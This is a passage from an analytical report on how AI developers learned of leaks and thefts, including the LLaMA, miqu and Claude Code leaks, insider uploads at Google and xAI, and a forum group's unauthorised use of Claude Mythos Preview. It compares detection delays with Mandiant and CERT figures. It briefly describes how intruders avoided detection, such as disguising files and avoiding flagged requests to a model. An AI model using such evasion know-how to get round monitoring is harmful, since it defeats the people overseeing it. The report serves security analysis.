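Both accounts trace the leak to a repository on Hugging Face. NewBeeNLP says that the repository disappeared again and that its owner had apparently failed to make it private in time. The owner could have been a Meta employee or a partner preparing to host the model, but neither source establishes this. If so, an insider carelessly exposed the weights and someone else spread them. The leak belongs under *exposed by publication*, though Meta or the repository's owner may have noticed the mistake before the copy reached 4chan.

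Few people could have done much with the leaked model before the official release. At 100 megabits per second, 820 GB takes about 18 hours to download, and the official version may have been out by then. Even at four bits per parameter, the weights would fill more than 200 GB, far more than a gaming graphics card can hold in memory. The leak did reveal early test results, which NewBeeNLP describes as better than those of OpenAI's GPT-4o on some tasks and worse on others.

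### Google's phone-chip secrets, 2023 to 2026

On 19 February 2026 the authorities arrested three engineers in San Jose: Samaneh Ghandali, her younger sister Soroor Ghandali, and Samaneh's husband, Mohammadjavad Khosravi. Prosecutors accuse them of stealing trade secrets from Google and other technology companies and sending some of the material to Iran. The case involves an AI developer but not its models. Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Googlers Charged With Stealing Phone Processor Secrets* (2026) identifies the Google technology as Tensor, the processor in Pixel phones.

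Samaneh was a hardware engineer at Google, and Soroor was an intern there. Both later moved to another technology company. Khosravi had applied unsuccessfully to Google several times and worked for a different company, which prosecutors call Company 2.

According to *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*, a release from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, Samaneh sent hundreds of Google files to an outside communications platform, in channels bearing the three defendants' first names. Soroor allegedly sent files there too. The group then copied Google's trade secrets to personal devices and to work devices belonging to the other employers.

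Google's internal security systems detected Samaneh's activity, and the company revoked her access in August 2023, about 30 months before the public learned of the suspected theft. Google told CNBC that it had discovered the suspected theft through routine monitoring and immediately alerted law enforcement, according to Antena 3's *Trei ingineri din Silicon Valley sunt acuzați de furtul secretelor comerciale*. It is unclear how long the transfers had continued before Google detected them.

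Google had missed Linwei Ding's main uploads, which ended that May. He had disguised his files and, according to Mint, sent them to a personal Google Cloud account. Google's software may have been more likely to flag files sent to an outside messaging platform.

After losing access, Samaneh allegedly signed an affidavit denying that she had shared Google's confidential information outside the company. She and Khosravi then looked up how to delete communications and how long a phone company keeps "messages to print out for court". Prosecutors say the couple also spent months photographing hundreds of screens displaying Google's and Company 2's information.

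The connection with Iran rests partly on a trip the couple made there in December 2023. The night before they left, Samaneh allegedly took about 24 photographs of Company 2's trade secrets on Khosravi's work screen. The photographs were opened on one of her devices while the couple were in Iran. This suggests that the material reached the country but does not show that anyone else received it.

The US Department of Justice charged the three with one count of conspiracy, twelve of theft or attempted theft of trade secrets and one of obstruction. The indictment does not charge economic espionage, so prosecutors do not have to prove that the defendants meant to help the Iranian government. NDTV, citing the New York Post, however, reported that they were accused of espionage.

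Courthouse News' *Silicon Valley engineer pleads not guilty to stealing trade secrets* reports that one of the three defendants pleaded not guilty and that all three were free on bond. NDTV says all three pleaded not guilty, but it says so in an AI-generated summary above its article, which is a less reliable source than Courthouse News, so the other two pleas remain unclear. No verdict is publicly known.

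### Claude Code, March 2026

Claude Code is Anthropic's tool for writing software with its Claude models. At the end of March 2026, the company accidentally published the tool's source code in a routine update. The first person known to have noticed the mistake was an outsider.

The leaked code was about 500,000 lines in roughly 1,900 files, according to *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* (Nolan, 2026). It was the code for Claude Code's harness, the software around the model that gives it instructions for using other programs and limits what it may do. The leak did not include any model weights. Some of Claude Code's abilities come from the harness, so a competitor could learn from the code without having Claude itself.

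Companies usually distribute this kind of software in scrambled form. A program called a bundler combines the source files, strips out comments and shortens names. A line such as "checkPermission(user, file)" might become "a(b,c)", which runs the same way but is hard for a person to understand. To help its programmers trace errors, the company can create a source map, a file that links the scrambled code to the original and often contains the original code as well.

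Anthropic included a source map in version 2.1.88 of Claude Code, which it uploaded to npm, a public service for installing software. The map was 59.8 MB, according to IBTimes UK's *More Open Than OpenAI* (2026). Chaofan Shou, an intern at the blockchain start-up Solayer Labs, found the file, recovered the code and posted it on X. DeepLearning.AI's *Inside Claude Code* dates the update to 30 March, while IBTimes UK puts it early on Tuesday 31 March. Both could be right, since it was still Monday evening in California when Tuesday began on the east coast.

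Anthropic promptly removed the package from npm and the code from GitHub, but users had already forked the code more than 40,000 times. The company confirmed the leak to VentureBeat (2026) and other outlets the same day. In a statement to Nolan, it blamed human error in packaging the release and said the leak had exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials. The case belongs under *exposed by publication*, though unusually Anthropic itself did the publishing. Anthropic may have learned of the error from Shou's post, but it has not said so.

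Roy Paz, a security researcher at LayerX Security, thought someone had bypassed the normal release safeguards. Anthropic denied this. If Anthropic was right, the safeguards had a gap, because they let through a package that contained the complete source code. A release script can block any package that contains a source map, and Anthropic had good reason to add such a check because an early version of Claude Code had exposed its original code in a similar way in February 2025.

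VentureBeat probably overstated the loss when it called the leak a "strategic hemorrhage of intellectual property" and described the code as a blueprint for competitors, noting that Claude Code was bringing in $2.5 billion a year. The tool's revenue also depends on the Claude models, which remained on Anthropic's servers. Customers already had the scrambled program on their own computers, and a determined competitor could have worked out part of its design from that. The source map let competitors read the code without that effort, including parts they might never have deciphered.

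The code also contained evidence of an unreleased model internally named Capybara. Anthropic had revealed that name a few days earlier, when it left nearly 3,000 files publicly accessible. One was a draft blog post about the model, which the post also called Mythos.

### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a preview of Mythos for selected companies. It considered the model too dangerous to release publicly because of its skill at finding weaknesses in software. Members of a private online forum reportedly gained access the same day. Bloomberg broke the story, and ETV Bharat's *Mythos Compromised?* (2026) relays its account.

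A person described as a contractor for Anthropic told Bloomberg that the group had combined the contractor's access with common online investigation tools. The group guessed the model's internet address partly from information exposed in a data breach at Mercor, a company that supplies AI developers with contract workers. The group's members belonged to a Discord channel where people look for information about unreleased models.

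They sent requests to a model running on servers that Anthropic or its suppliers controlled, and they are not reported to have copied its weights. Cutting off their access would therefore stop them from using it.

The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, which are good evidence that it could use the model. Its claim to have access to other unreleased Anthropic models is less well supported. The members reportedly avoided cybersecurity tasks to attract less attention. This would have made them harder to find by searching for dangerous requests, though connection records might still have revealed them.

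Anthropic said it was investigating the report and had no evidence that the access extended beyond a supplier's systems. It did not say whether it had noticed the group before Bloomberg asked. If it had not, the case belongs under *exposed by use*, because the intruders revealed themselves by showing a reporter what they could do.

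## Who noticed first: the cases compared

The table below lists the losses roughly in the order they began. Linwei Ding's uploads, the copying at xAI and the recordings at OpenAI each take up two rows because the company learned of the two parts separately. "By" a date means on or before it. In the last column, "victim", "publication" and "use" stand for *found by the victim*, *exposed by publication* and *exposed by use*.

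| Case | What was taken | By whom | When | When the victim learned | What revealed it | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Ding's main uploads | Chip and data-centre documents | Ding (proven at trial, appeal pending) | 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023 | About 29 December 2023 | Investor pitch, then old logs | Use |
| Stable Diffusion | Weights | Unknown, probably a research recipient | Unknown, by 17 August 2022 | Unknown | Copy on 4chan | Publication |
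| NovelAI | Weights and source code | Unknown intruder | 6 October 2022 | Unknown, by about 10 October 2022 | Files on 4chan | Publication (provisional) |
| OpenAI's internal forum | Technical discussions | Unknown hacker | Early 2023 | By April 2023 | Unknown | Victim (probable) |
| LLaMA | Weights | Unknown, apparently an approved recipient | 24 February to 3 March 2023 | Unknown, by 7 March 2023 | Torrent on 4chan | Publication |
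| Google's phone chips | Processor documents | Three engineers (alleged) | Unknown, by August 2023 | By August 2023 | Google's monitoring | Victim |
| Google, Ding's later upload | More files | Ding (admitted to Google, according to prosecutors) | 2 December 2023 | By 8 December 2023 | Google's monitoring | Victim |
| Mistral's miqu | Weights | A customer's employee (according to Mistral) | Unknown, by 28 January 2024 | By 31 January 2024 | Files on Hugging Face | Publication |
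| Llama 3.1 405B | Weights, reportedly | Unknown | Unknown, by 23 July 2024 | Unknown | Copy on 4chan | Publication |
| xAI, Li | Confidential files, including source code | Li (admitted, according to xAI) | 25 July 2025 | 11 August 2025 | Log review | Victim |
| xAI, Fraiture | Source code | Fraiture (alleged) | 31 July 2025 | Unknown, by 24 September 2025 | Unknown | Victim (probable) |
| Claude Code | Source code | Anthropic's own error (admitted) | 30 or 31 March 2026 | By 31 March 2026 | Probably an outsider's post on X | Publication |
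| Claude Mythos Preview | Use of the model, not its weights | Members of an online forum (their own claim) | From 7 April 2026 | Unknown | Demonstration to a reporter | Use (provisional) |
| OpenAI, September recordings | Dozens of conversations | Alfozan (alleged, pleaded not guilty) | September 2026 | Unknown, by 23 November 2026 | Search of his computer | Criminal investigation |
| OpenAI, hidden recorder | Unknown, possibly nothing | Alfozan (alleged, pleaded not guilty) | About 28 September 2026 | 30 September 2026 | Staff found the device | Victim |

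All five losses of weights came to light through publication. The cases that victims discovered themselves, or probably did, involved code, documents, a forum breach and a hidden recorder. One explanation is that people who take weights usually want others to run the model, so they publish it. Another is that developers fail to notice when someone takes weights and keeps them private, so those thefts never appear on a list like this one. The known cases are consistent with both explanations.

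### How long each loss went unnoticed

Some of the dates are precise enough to calculate a delay. Others only set an upper limit.

| Loss | Counted from | Time until the developer knew |
|---|---|---|
| Ding, main uploads | First upload, 21 May 2022 | 587 days (about 19 months) |
| Ding, main uploads | Last upload, 2 May 2023 | 241 days |
| Ding, later upload | 2 December 2023 | 6 days at most |
| Li | 25 July 2025 | 17 days |
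| Fraiture | 31 July 2025 | 55 days at most |
| OpenAI's hidden recorder | About 28 September 2026 | About 2 days |
| OpenAI's September recordings | Date of each recording | Roughly 1 to 12 weeks |
| LLaMA | Applications open, 24 February 2023 | 11 days at most |
| miqu | Training ends, September 2023 | About 4 months at most |

If Ding copied files at an even pace, the average file had been in his private account for 414 days when Google found out. This average measures the loss better than either end of the range, because he did not have all the files from the first day.

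The two-day figure for OpenAI applies only to the recorder behind the television, not to the earlier September conversations that prosecutors say they found on Alfozan's computer.

We can infer little about how well Meta was watching from the short limit on how long the LLaMA leak could have gone unnoticed, because the leaker posted the weights soon after getting them, and from then on anyone could tell Meta.

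### Motive, access and a reason to look

Someone who leaks a model so that others can run it has to publicize it, so the developer hears about it too. Someone who steals to start a company or impress a new employer has to convince only a few people, and can do so in private. Rongshu's chief executive told investors in April 2023 that Ding was its chief technology officer, 256 days before Google learned of Ding's later pitch for Zhisuan. Google learned of that pitch 35 days after it took place, even though it was at a well-known start-up event. *Exposed by use* therefore depends on somebody in the audience who knows the employer, or on news of the event reaching someone who does.

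Who notices a leak first also depends on the type of access. Better logging at Meta or Mistral would probably not have revealed the LLaMA or miqu leak earlier, because approved recipients could copy the models on their own computers. But an employee who copies files from a company laptop usually leaves some trace on the company's systems.

Ding and Li both left traces, and both tried to disguise the files. According to the US Department of Justice, Ding pasted the contents of Google's documents into Apple Notes on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them. A security program looking for exact copies of known documents would not have recognised them. xAI says Li renamed and compressed files, which seems a roughly comparable disguise, so disguise can't explain why Ding's theft went unnoticed for 587 days and Li's for 17.

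A better explanation is that xAI examined the relevant records soon after the copying and Google did not. Li had resigned two weeks before the review, although xAI calls the review routine. Ding had announced no plans to leave when he made his main uploads. xAI was also much younger and had far fewer staff, which may have made an unusual transfer easier to spot.

Google reacted quickly when Ding uploaded files from China on 2 December 2023, but it isn't clear how it detected the upload. A colleague had been scanning Ding's badge in California to make him appear present. If Ding used Google's network from China on a day when this happened, that should have triggered Google's alert for a badge and an account in different places.

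There is no sign that an alert went off. Ding made the upload two days before the first known scan of his badge, so the two could not have triggered an alert together. Google also did not watch the footage of the building's entrance until about 29 December. An alert three weeks earlier would have given investigators an obvious reason to check who was using his badge.

The evidence at OpenAI was of a different kind, a physical recorder. The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that it was in a USB port on the back of the television, wrapped in toilet paper. A USB port can supply power, so the device could probably have stayed there without anyone returning to charge it. But a recorder has to remain in the room to work, so staff can find it even if nobody ever uses the recordings. OpenAI said it had evidence that the employee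 planned to hide more devices around the building, which would have recorded more meetings but also given staff more chances to find one.

### If the taker had kept quiet

Developers that discovered a loss on their own would have learned of it even if the person responsible had neither published nor used the material. The only doubt is whether the company's account is complete. In the other cases, we can only guess whether the developer would have found out, because that depends on what its records contained and whether anyone would have looked.

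| Loss | Would the victim have learned? | Confidence | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, main uploads | Possibly | Low | Google had the logs but had not searched them in full |
| Ding, later upload | Yes | High | Google questioned him before it knew of his pitch |
| Google's phone chips | Yes, for the file transfers | High | Google revoked access long before the arrests |
| OpenAI's hidden recorder | Yes | High | Staff found it in place |
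| xAI, Li | Yes | Fairly high | xAI gives a date and sent a demand letter that day |
| xAI, Fraiture | Probably | Moderate | xAI gives a precise date and method of copying |
| OpenAI's internal forum | Probably | Low | Nothing is known to have surfaced first |
| OpenAI's September recordings | Only by way of the recorder | Moderate | No sign of earlier suspicion |
| NovelAI | Possibly | Low | An intruder may have left traces |
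| Claude Mythos Preview | Possibly | Low | Every request passed through a supplier's systems |
| Claude Code | Possibly | Low | Anthropic could have noticed the file itself |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Probably not | Low | The source of the copy is uncertain |
| Stable Diffusion | Probably not | Moderate | A recipient was probably the source |
| LLaMA | Almost certainly not | High | The leaker apparently had permission to download it |
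| miqu | Almost certainly not | High | The customer already had a copy |

Asking what would have happened if the leakers had kept the published models private is a little artificial, because they evidently wanted people to have them. A silent leak would more realistically involve someone with a different aim. For instance, an approved LLaMA recipient might have passed the weights privately to a company that Meta had turned down. The company could have used them on its own servers for years, and Meta would have seen only an ordinary download by an approved researcher. A watermark like miqu's would not have helped until Mistral had a suspicious copy to examine.

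The NovelAI case is harder to judge. The intruder had to get into at least one restricted code repository, which may have recorded an unfamiliar address or an unusually large download. But the company was young and coping with heavy demand for a service it had launched three days earlier, so it may not have had anyone free to check. Detection was possible, but we can't say much more without knowing how the intruder got in.

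The Claude Code leak would have stayed quiet only if everyone who noticed the source map had said nothing. Even then, Anthropic might have spotted the file while preparing the next version, because it added almost 60 MB to the package. But the company had already published original code in a similar way in 2025, so it isn't safe to assume that anyone would have checked.

The Mythos group had to send a new request every time it used the model, and each request could have exposed the group. Suppose each weekly review of connection records has a 5% chance of detecting it. Over 26 weeks, the chance that at least one review detects it is 1 − 0.95²⁶, or about 74%. Someone who copies a file once makes only one transfer that the developer could notice.

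That calculation assumes each review has an independent chance of detecting the theft. It would be badly wrong if all the reviews shared the same weakness. A program that cannot detect a confidential document pasted into Apple Notes will miss the hundredth upload for the same reason it missed the first. Ding uploaded more than 1,000 files over almost a year, and the repetition did not expose him.

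In the phone-chip case, Google's monitoring found the alleged file transfers, which led to a criminal investigation. Without that investigation, Google would probably never have learned about the photographs the couple later allegedly took of its information.

### Ding's logs and the outside event

Ding's main uploads are the mixed case, because Google's logs contained the evidence but Google searched them in full only after it heard about his pitch.

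Google might have found the uploads even without knowing about Zhisuan. Ding resigned 18 days after telling its investigator that he did not intend to leave. A manager or investigator who noticed this would have had a strong reason to look at his records again.

However, Google had apparently not searched the older logs even after it caught the December upload. Ding's resignation is not known to have prompted a search either, though Google heard about the pitch only three days later. Had it not heard, it would have had until his flight to Beijing on 7 January to act. It seems slightly more likely than not that he would have left with the main uploads undiscovered. Confidence in this judgement should be low because it depends on Google's internal procedures, most of which are not public.

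The outside event would have been far less useful if Google had deleted its logs quickly. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), an annual report on breaches from Mandiant, a security business owned by Google, describes 90 days as a standard period for keeping logs and calls it insufficient for long intrusions. On 29 December 2023, a 90-day archive would have reached back only to 30 September and contained none of the uploads in Ding's main series. The FBI might still have found the files in his private account, but Google would have had much less evidence to give investigators.

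Mandiant also advises companies to send logs immediately to a central store, because intruders often erase the records on a machine they control, as Li allegedly did on his work laptop.

### Detection figures from outside AI

Mandiant investigated intrusions in more than 16 industries in 2025. The victim detected the activity first in 52% of cases, up from 43% a year earlier. An outside organisation told the victim in 34%, and the attacker did in the remaining 14%.

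Attackers who announce themselves mostly do so because they want money. In 44% of ransomware cases, the attacker was the first to tell the victim. None of the people in the table who leaked an AI model is known to have demanded a ransom, but they still revealed their own thefts by giving the model away.

The median time before detection was 14 days, up from 11 in 2024 and close to the 17 days xAI took to find Li's copying. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers, who get technical jobs at foreign companies, usually under false identities. These workers are the closest match in the figures to an employee like Ding, whose first upload went unnoticed for almost five times that median. Delays that long are not unheard of among patient intruders. In cases involving BRICKSTORM, a program that gives an attacker hidden access to a network, the average was 393 days.

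In *M-Trends 2026*, Mandiant Consulting vice president Kutscher (2026) groups insiders with espionage groups because both try to stay undetected for as long as possible. The known AI cases only partly fit this description. Li allegedly copied what he wanted in a single day and resigned three days later, so he had little need to stay.

The numbers also measure different things. Mandiant counts the time an attacker spends inside a network before detection. Ding had had legitimate access to Google's network since 2019, so the delay in his case runs from the first improper copy. Companies hire an investigator only once they know or suspect that something is wrong. Mandiant's clients therefore exclude victims that never found out, and probably include few whose loss was obvious from the start, such as a company that sees its own model on 4chan. Its figures also exclude cases where the recipient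 of a restricted release breaks the terms, because nobody has intruded on a network.

The CERT Program at Carnegie Mellon University has studied insiders more directly. By 2011 its database contained more than 550 cases, including fraud, sabotage and theft of intellectual property, and its researchers had analysed 48 of the thefts in detail. This work led them to pay special attention to insiders who were about to leave. In *Justification of a Pattern for Detecting Intellectual Property Theft by Departing Insiders*, Moore, McIntire and colleagues (2013) argued for a method of catching employees who take material when they leave.

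That approach suits some of the AI cases. A review of each departing employee's last month could have caught Li, as well as Fraiture, who allegedly copied files after accepting another job. It could also have caught Ding's December upload, which came 24 days before he resigned. It would not have applied to Alfozan, who had not resigned when OpenAI found the recorder. Nor would it have helped Meta or Mistral, because the people who apparently leaked their models worked for someone else.

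In separate research, CERT studied insiders who took material to benefit foreign governments or organisations (Collins, Spooner and colleagues, 2013, in *Spotlight On*). An employer may find such cases harder to notice when the new business is abroad, as Google's slow discovery of Zhisuan suggests.

CERT's research predates the current AI industry, and its cases come from many kinds of organisation. Most of these had nothing like model weights, which a thief can use immediately and thousands of hobbyists would gladly download. That demand gives people a reason to publish a stolen model that they would not have with a customer list or machine plans. AI developers also give early copies to researchers and customers, and their engineers often move to direct competitors. Material taken from AI developers is therefore likely to be published more often than in CERT's cases, and theft shortly before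 a new job may also be more common.

### Thefts that nobody noticed

A list of known cases cannot include a theft that nobody noticed, so the share found by the victim is not a detection rate. Suppose there were 100 thefts, and the thief published the material in 20 of them and kept it private in the other 80. If developers discovered and disclosed 20 of the private thefts, the list would contain 40 cases, half of them found by the victim, and 60 thefts would still be unknown. If developers discovered and disclosed only five, the list would contain 25 cases, a fifth of them found by the victim. Companies can also lower that share by keeping quiet about a theft they know of, as OpenAI did with its forum breach. The six rows out of 15 marked "victim" therefore cannot be compared with Mandiant's 52%, and a change in that proportion over the next few years might mean only that more leakers had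 decided to publish.
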